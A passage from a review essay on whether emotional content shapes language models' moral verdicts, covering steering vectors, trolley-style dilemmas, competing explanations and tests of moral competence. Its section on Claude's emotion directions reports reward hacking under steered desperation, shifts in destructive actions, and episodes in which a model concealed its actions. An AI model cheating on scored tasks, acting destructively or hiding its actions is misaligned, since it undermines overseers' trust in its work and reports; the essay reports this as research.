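The average for ETHICS, the benchmark of moral judgments, fell by a similar amount, from 65.5% to 62.8%, but accuracy on its commonsense questions fell much further, from 70.8% to 58.6%. Two of the benchmark's five parts stayed at 49.7% and 50.1% for every vector and strength, which made the drop in the average smaller. The model probably gave nearly the same answer to every question in those two parts. At −1, the strength that roughly cancels the emotional shift, commonsense accuracy was still 69.4%. Mild steering therefore does little harm, but strong steering weakens some of the moral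 judgment it is meant to adjust.

### What else the direction may carry

A steering vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, which here includes length, stakes and urgency as well as emotion. Sauter and Schirmer chose the layer by training a simple classifier to tell vivid versions from plain ones using the hidden states, and the classifier could have relied partly on length.

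The weighting favours dilemmas in which the vivid text made the model more likely to break the rule, and the hidden state at the last token already reflects the answer the model is about to give. The vector may therefore also push the model directly towards the rule-breaking option. Sauter and Schirmer found that weighted vectors worked better than unweighted ones and attribute this to reduced noise, but weighting could also help by strengthening this direct push. An unweighted vector would be a fairer test of whether emotional content affects the verdict.

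*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* shows that a vector's name can be misleading. Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism. They tested the vectors on three models, including the same Llama model, and scored how far every answer applied each theory. Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. The vectors moved both scores in the same way, and at the lower of two strengths they often produced word-for-word identical answers.

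The reason is that the two vectors are nearly the same. Any two vectors can be written as

*v*₁ = *s* + *d* and *v*₂ = *s* − *d*

where *s* is their average and *d* is half their difference. In Xu and Sun's vectors, *d* accounts for only 5 to 8% of the squared length. The rest amounts to a request to apply some ethical theory, whichever it is. A test against random vectors would have missed this, because both vectors have a real effect. However, vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did push answers in different directions, so the method can isolate some qualities, and emotion may be one of them.

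Researchers could easily run the same check on the emotional vector. They could apply the vector built from stated benefits to the same dilemmas, along with a third vector built by adding neutral sentences of equal length. If all three raised rule-breaking equally, emotion would have no special role, and the model would most likely have learned to treat any added detail as a reason to act.

Even a vector free of these problems might act through a part of the model that handles good and bad in general. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, adding a single direction changed moral judgments, judgments of manners or prudence, and judgments of how good a thing or situation was. They also located the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier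 tokens to later ones) with the most influence on moral answers. These heads mattered as much for phrases in which something good or bad happened to a person as for phrases about someone's conduct, unless the prompt contained the word "morally". A description of a hostage's screams also presents something bad happening to a person, so it may affect the verdict through the same general part of the model.

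### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started from emotions instead of dilemmas. As Peiris (2026) recounts in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, they used stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each depicting one of 171 emotions, to find a direction for each emotion in the model's hidden states. The directions were arranged roughly by valence and arousal, as psychologists arrange human emotions. Each became active where its emotion was relevant to the text, whether that emotion belonged to a fictional character, a user or the model, and did not track a lasting mood.

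Strengthening the "desperation" direction or weakening the "calm" direction made the model more likely to reward hack, which means cheating on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they were scored. Anthropic later applied the method to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent, while negative emotions made them rarer, which Anthropic attributes to the model pausing to reason before acting.

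The outcomes that Peiris describes concern what the model did or which tasks it preferred, not its moral verdicts. Conduct is an unreliable guide to judgment, since a model steered towards desperation might cheat on a test and still condemn a student who did the same. To test whether steering also affects moral judgment, researchers could apply these directions while Claude judges pairs such as the trolley and footbridge cases, and see whether any of them changes the gap between its two verdicts.

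Peiris doubts that the directions represent emotions at all. He proposes that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that the emotion directions pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. One of his arguments is that strengthening desperation increased cheating without making the model's writing sound desperate. This is weak evidence, since a state can influence what someone does without showing in how they write. Stronger evidence is that a direction for perfectionism, a personality trait, made the Mythos model as careful as one for paranoia did. Anthropic's own analysis of task preferences is also hard to explain by emotion alone. The emotion directions active on tasks the model preferred were consistently high in arousal (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently positive in valence (−0.14 to 0.22).

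Peiris proposes applying the emotion directions to episodes in which the Mythos model concealed its actions. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with other tools. If no emotion direction were active during the concealment, something other than emotion would have to explain it. A similar test would separate suffering from urgency in vivid dilemmas. Researchers could build one direction from texts about urgency without suffering, such as a chemical tank about to explode in an empty building, and another from texts about suffering without urgency, such as an old man's grief for a brother who died decades ago. They could then see which direction changes the verdict on the hostages.

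Even if a direction represents fear, the fear need not be the model's own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a character or a user, and that an internal feature can affect behaviour without any accompanying experience. A model has to represent fear in some form to write a convincing frightened character, whether or not it feels anything. The Anthropic directions are active for anyone's emotion, so steering along one also leaves open whom the model attributes the emotion to. That attribution can affect the verdict, as with remorse.

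### Other internal interventions

Most other emotion-steering studies measure the tone of a model's writing. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), for example, a vector for fear made a model produce more fearful sentences, and *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used steering to rewrite sentences in several languages to express a different emotion. These studies confirm that emotion-related directions affect a model's output, but a model whose tone changes may still reach the same verdict on a moral dilemma.

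Steering can also damage a model's output. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know how the texts had been produced agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text broke down into garbled profanity. If a model steered that strongly gave harsher moral verdicts, the cause might be this damage rather than anger. Results also depend on how the emotion directions are found. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but Anthropic's method, applied directly to their hidden states, did not produce directions organised by valence in any of them. Emotion vectors from a small open model may therefore differ from those in Claude.

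*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested an intervention closer to moral judgment, altering a model's internal representations of the motives it attributes to people. The model had initially rated prosocial motives 0.53 scale points higher than people did and individualistic motives 0.89 points lower. The intervention moved its ratings towards human levels, while random changes of the same size ruined its output. The same approach could show whether a narrator's anger lowers a model's rating of an act by making the motive seem worse. Researchers would add the anger to the story, keep the representation of the motive as it was without the anger, and check whether the rating still falls.

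Tak and colleagues steered emotions and measured moral verdicts. In their welfare test, steering towards anger had the same effect as steering towards sadness, whereas the two emotions have different effects in people. The two vectors, like Xu and Sun's, may mostly contain something they share, such as emotional intensity. Steering along the difference between them would remove the shared part, but this might not work. In Xu and Sun's experiment, the corresponding difference recovered only about a tenth of the separation that a plain instruction achieved.

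## Competing explanations of emotion-like verdicts

Steering can show that a direction inside a model affects its verdicts, but not why training produced that effect. There are four main explanations. The model may have learned links between emotion and judgment from human text. It may be repeating the usual answers to famous dilemmas in its training data. It may have been trained for safety in a way that makes it avoid endorsing direct harm. Or emotional wording may carry information that matters to the case. Several can be true at once, and the explanation that fits the footbridge verdicts may not fit the response to vivid suffering.

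All four explanations predict roughly what models do on the standard cases. The table lists three tests for which their predictions differ. "Gap" means lower approval when the agent uses personal force. An example of an unrelated emotion is a judge's anger about a delayed train.

| Explanation | New stories, with and without a push | Same model before and after safety training | Unrelated emotion |
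|---|---|---|---|
| Links absorbed from text | Gap remains | Gap exists before training | Verdict shifts |
| Recall of famous dilemmas | Gap shrinks or disappears | Gap exists before training, on famous cases | No shift |
| Safety training | Gap remains, with refusals | Gap grows | No shift |
| Relevant information | Gap remains only if the push differs in something that matters | No change | No shift |

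### Links absorbed from human text

In Saim and Jiang's explanation, models train on posts, comments and news stories by people whose feelings shaped the judgments they wrote down. A model can learn from this text which verdict tends to follow which emotional cue, without reasoning about emotion. Because these links aren't specific to one story, they should carry over to unfamiliar cases and move the model's verdicts in the same direction as people's.

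The direction of the models' shifts mostly fits the explanation that they learned these patterns from human text. Vivid descriptions of suffering shifted nearly all of the 22 models Sauter and Schirmer tested towards relieving it, as they did people, and positive emotion words raised ratings in six of the seven models Saim and Jiang tested. In Raiyan's donation experiments, the base version of Llama 3 70B favoured a named victim by nearly as much as the instruction-tuned version did, so most of that preference probably came from the pretraining text. The explanation has less support for individual dilemmas, where the models' shifts hardly matched people's, although the human data were too noisy to settle the matter.

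Text also records what people believe about emotion, which can differ from how emotion affects them. Where the two differ, this explanation predicts that models will follow the written beliefs. GPT-4o's wrong prediction of the judges' votes in the war-crimes appeal fits this prediction, and Tak and colleagues' disgust result may be another example.

### Recall of famous dilemmas

A model's training data may include the footbridge case hundreds of times, usually with the remark that most people refuse to push. If the model is repeating that answer, its verdicts on vivid and less vivid dilemmas should differ less when the vivid story doesn't resemble the footbridge case.

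When Himmelreich described the two cases instead of naming them, the gap shrank in o3-mini and o3 but grew in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so recall alone can't explain the results. This is a weak test, because a described trolley is still easy to recognise. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which presents software for giving psychological tests to models, disguises the trolley problem better by retelling it as an airplane crash. Its undisguised version uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's original wording, which is easy to identify because it mentions a "Mrs. Foot", a joking reference to Philippa Foot, the philosopher who devised the trolley case. But all the versions involve diverting a threat. Testing whether disguise shrinks the gap would also require a matching disguised version of the push case.

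#### Newly generated dilemmas

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) generated many new stories from a diagram of causes and effects. The diagram specifies three features: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent someone else's act. GPT-4 then filled in the people and events, and a program assembled the eight possible versions of each story. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive residents of a place they love.

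A hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated ten of these stories. Both people and models found an act less permissible when the harm was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. The differences in people's ratings were small, an estimated 0.09 for harm as a means and 0.24 for avoidable harm. Fränken and colleagues had also expected people to judge acting more harshly than failing to act, but the estimated difference was 0.08 in the opposite direction.

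The models had no standard answer about Noor's park to recall, and closing a park is hardly the kind of harm that safety training targets. So these models can apply the distinction between means and side effects, one of the two differences between the trolley and footbridge cases, without help from memory or safety training. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories it later judged, and the stories mark the distinction with phrases such as "as a means to". The models may have responded to that wording without working out the causal structure. The stories also contain no violence, so they don't test the effect of personal force.

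Yang and colleagues' program varies personal force, intention and whether the agent benefits independently, giving eight versions of each of 23 dilemmas. Their main results cover intention and benefit but not personal force. When the dilemmas were presented as text, making the harm a means rather than a side effect lowered Llama 3.2 90B's log odds of acting by 0.42, enough to lower a 40% chance of acting to about 30%. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect. The sensitivity to intention in Fränken and colleagues' stories therefore appears in some models but not others, and the effect of personal force in unfamiliar stories remains unmeasured.

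To measure it, researchers could write pairs like this one. A driverless forklift is heading for five warehouse workers and will stop only after it hits someone. In the first version, the agent shoves a colleague into its path. In the second, the agent presses a button that slides the platform under the colleague into its path. Both versions use the colleague as a means, and only the first involves personal force. Let *G* be approval of the button minus approval of the shove, and compare it with the same difference for the footbridge, where the agent either pushes the man or drops him through a trap door:

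contribution of recall ≈ *G*(footbridge) − *G*(new stories)

If *G* is 50 points on the footbridge dilemma and averages 20 over many new stories, recall accounts for roughly 30 of the 50 points. A capable model may still recognise the familiar dilemma behind a new story. Researchers could ask it in a separate session which well-known problem each story resembles, then check whether *G* is smaller in the stories it fails to recognise.

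### Safety training

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a model trained not to help with violence may also avoid saying that someone should push a man to his death. For this reason, Keshmirian and colleagues expected their models to react more strongly to personal, active harm. If this explanation is right, models should refuse more often in personal cases than in impersonal ones, and the gap should grow with more of this training.

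The refusals appear in the footbridge case, but o3-mini's disappeared when the prompt described the case in full, so the refusals seem to depend more on the prompt's wording than on the act. Explaining the rest of the gap requires a different test, because a model can answer "no" without refusing.

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with up to 26 billion parameters on 90 dilemmas, including trolley cases, medical trade-offs and choices between people, animals and robots. The models first chose without guidance, then with a ranked list of moral rules to follow. Without guidance, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm above reducing total harm. Singh and colleagues link this default to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer.

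Singh and colleagues count a refusal, or a reply that their program can't read, as a decision to do nothing, which may make the default look firmer than it is. In the footbridge case, doing nothing also avoids direct harm, so these replies count as respecting the rule against pushing. Explicit instructions to put minimising total harm first moved the models towards utilitarian choices, although some models followed the ranking poorly. The default therefore looks more like a preference that a prompt can override than a prohibition. Scores were higher when the top rule was to avoid direct harm than when it was to minimise total harm. Singh and colleagues infer that models recognise forbidden acts more easily than they compare harms, but they also state that scores under different rankings are not comparable.

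All ten models had already had instruction training, so the study can't show what that training changed. Other evidence for the explanation can't show this either. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to follow moral rules more firmly than older ones. Scherrer and colleagues had found much more indecision in the models of 2023. Safety training increased over that period, but the models and their training data also grew. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company gave weight to similar moral concerns. Shared training practices would explain this, though the author does not claim to have established that they do.

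Yang and colleagues' experiments with pictures come closer to removing the influence of safety training, which they argue developers apply mostly to text. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer dilemmas posed in text but almost never refused those posed in pictures. Llama 3.2 90B's aversion to harm as a means also vanished, going from −0.42 with text to +0.06 with pictures, as we would expect if safety training produced the aversion. But pictures also made Llama ignore the number of lives at stake and weakened nearly all the models' preference for saving people over animals. Safety training is probably not the source of the ability to count, so poor use of the text inside the pictures better explains all three changes in judgment.

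LLaVA 34B provides some evidence against the explanation that safety training makes models avoid causing harm. This research model had little safety training, yet it chose to act only about 10% of the time when given the dilemmas as text. It may have tended to avoid causing harm even without such training. It may also have leaned towards "no", since the prompt called for "only yes or no", always in that order.

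To decide between the explanations, researchers could give the forklift stories to one model before and after its safety training. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, but researchers can measure the probabilities it assigns to "acceptable" and "wrong" as the next word after "What he did was". If *G* is 5 points before the training and 20 after it, the training explains most of the gap in new stories. If *G* is already 20 before the training, the gap must come from the text.

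### Relevant information

Some emotional details should affect a verdict, even if the judge feels nothing. A hostage's scream shows that she is alive and in distress, and anger may reveal a motive. If models respond only to such information, they are adjusting their verdicts as a careful, unemotional judge would.

Remorse raised ratings in most models even though it is an unpleasant emotion, so those models were not simply lowering ratings in response to unpleasant words. They may have taken into account what remorse reveals, but they could also have learned to link remorse with forgiveness because people often write forgivingly about those who show it. The two explanations predict different verdicts only where a cue carries no relevant information, or where neutral language conveys the same facts.

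Relevant information can't explain every shift. For example, three of the seven models Saim and Jiang tested ranked unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to a fifth of groups, and GPT-3.5 accepted more offers of the same value when told it was happy. But these models are small or old, and GPT-5.1 rarely ranked unreasonable claims higher.

The explanation also covers part of the gap between pushing and switching, because a push is less certain to work. Let *p* be the probability that the man's body stops the trolley. Pushing him leads to 1 + 5(1 − *p*) expected deaths, and doing nothing leads to 5. Pushing therefore saves lives on average only if

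1 + 5(1 − *p*) < 5, or *p* > 1/5

A judge who cares only about the number of deaths would reject the push if it had a 15% chance of working and accept it if it had a 50% chance. Moderate doubt could lower a rating without reversing the verdict. Researchers could test whether doubt affects the model's judgment by asking it how likely the push is to work and checking whether its approval rises when the story guarantees success.

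### If a model matches people

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint about harmless acts that break taboos, begins from the common assumptions that affect drives human moral judgment and that language models have no emotional experience. If both are true and a model still gives humanlike verdicts, the human pattern of verdicts does not seem to require emotion.

If a language model that feels nothing gives the same pattern of verdicts as people, that would show that some system can produce the pattern without feeling anything at the time, but not that people produce it that way. A student can hand in correct algebra answers by copying a classmate, but the classmate still had to do the algebra. Similarly, models learn from verdicts that people wrote down, so if emotion produced those verdicts, the match depends indirectly on emotion.

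A match is therefore weak evidence in the dispute between Greene's theory and the moral grammar theories. Let *E* be the claim that emotion causes the human pattern. Evidence favours *E* over its denial to the extent that the ratio

P(match | *E*) / P(match | not *E*)

differs from 1. A model that learned to imitate human verdicts would match them whether those verdicts came from emotion or from unconscious principles, so the ratio is close to 1. A model that had never read about people's reactions to direct harm would provide better evidence. If it had learned only general principles about intention and consequences and still rejected the push, the pattern could arise without any emotional source. Building one would be difficult, since stories and news reports are full of such reactions.

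The assumption that models lack emotion is also open to question. Claude has internal directions that represent emotions and affect its behavior. Whether these count as emotions depends partly on whether an emotion has to be felt. Someone who thinks it doesn't could accept that a model's verdicts match human ones because of emotion in the model as well as in the people who wrote its training text.

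### If a model differs from people

When a model's verdicts differ from people's, critics can argue that the model lacks moral competence. Feelings direct people's attention to what is at stake, and a judge without feelings may overlook it, as most models overlooked the possible pregnancy in the Reddit post about emergency contraception. If such omissions are typical, these models miss reasons that any good judge should consider.

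The argument assumes that the human response is the right one. People in a good mood are more willing to push the man off the footbridge, but their mood doesn't make pushing more acceptable. A model that ignored this kind of mood would respond differently from people, and more reliably.

#### Greene and Kahane on the footbridge

Joshua Greene thinks the usual footbridge verdict is partly an error too. In *Moral Tribes* (2013) he moves from how people reach the verdict to how far anyone should trust it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

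1. People disapprove of the sacrifice more when the agent's own muscles deliver the force.
2. Whether muscles or a mechanism deliver the force makes no moral difference.
3. So the disapproval is partly a response to something irrelevant, and to that extent it is poor evidence that pushing is wrong.

The experiments support only the first step. The second is a moral claim, and someone who thinks killing by hand is worse in itself can reject it. Greene doesn't want people to lose the aversion, which prevents much ordinary violence. He thinks it misleads them in the unusual case where violence saves lives.

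Even if we accept the second step, the argument discounts only part of the verdict. In the 19 dilemmas that Greene and colleagues re-sorted, removing personal force while keeping the harm as a means moved the rating only about halfway to the rating for side effects without force. The other half depends on the difference between a means and a side effect, which many philosophers consider morally important, so discounting it requires a separate argument.

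The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that approving of the sacrifice may reflect self-centred attitudes rather than an impartial concern for the greater good. Himmelreich cites two of Kahane's 2015 works for this objection, *Sidetracked by Trolleys* and a study with colleagues. A utilitarian accepts harm to one person because everyone's welfare counts equally. Someone who doesn't mind harming others will also push the man, so researchers can't tell the two apart by their answers to the dilemma.

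A model that approves of pushing the man off the footbridge may have avoided a human error, as Greene's account suggests, or may merely lack an aversion to violence, as Kahane's suggests. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire to distinguish these possibilities. Their results favour Kahane's caution, because discussion made most of their models more tolerant of harm for a greater good but made none of them significantly more impartial.

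The two readings are compatible. Greene may be right that personal force is morally irrelevant, and a model that endorses pushing may still do so for a bad reason.

### Right answers and right reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of considerations that matter morally. They argue that current tests measure only performance. Joshua May, a philosopher and coauthor, told the UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that he doubts current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

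One obstacle is the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. A model that has learned that "most people refuse to push" can write a good paragraph about human dignity even if dignity had no influence on its verdict.

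Haas and colleagues recommend questions that models can't have seen, and tests that change one feature at a time. A competent model should change its verdict only when the changed feature is morally relevant. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but lying to keep a surprise party secret usually isn't. The day of the week on which someone lies shouldn't affect the verdict. Models also need to give the same verdict under different question formats, because some have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

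Models' performance does seem to depend on whether the questions are new. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models did well on the standard stories used in earlier research, but several did worse than people on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The emotion studies mostly use short stories that make the important facts obvious, so they may overstate how well models can find them.

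Asking a model for its reasons is a poor substitute for such tests. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the explanations of 13 models with the actions they chose, using a psychological scale that ranks moral reasoning from obedience to abstract principle. The explanations clustered near the top of the scale, above those of most adults, but some models gave them for choices that fit much lower on the scale. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes challenging each step of a model's argument instead, on the theory that imitated reasoning should fail under specific questions. If a model rejects pushing someone into the trolley's path because it uses that person as a means, a questioner could ask about the looped track, where turning the trolley uses a person in the same way. The model should then either reject turning the trolley or explain the difference. However,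 a model could still pass by imitating published arguments, since philosophers have written about the loop for decades.

Changing one feature at a time works only if the tester knows which features matter, and Greene and his critics disagree about whether personal force does. A test that marked the usual human answer as correct would penalise a model for agreeing with Greene. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue against treating agreement with human verdicts as the standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) extends the objection to comparisons with expert ethicists, because reasonable moral outlooks differ. It proposes testing for structural conditions that competence requires under any of these outlooks. For emotional wording, a judge's irritation about a delayed train is a good candidate for such a test, because almost every moral outlook treats it as irrelevant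 to someone else's case.
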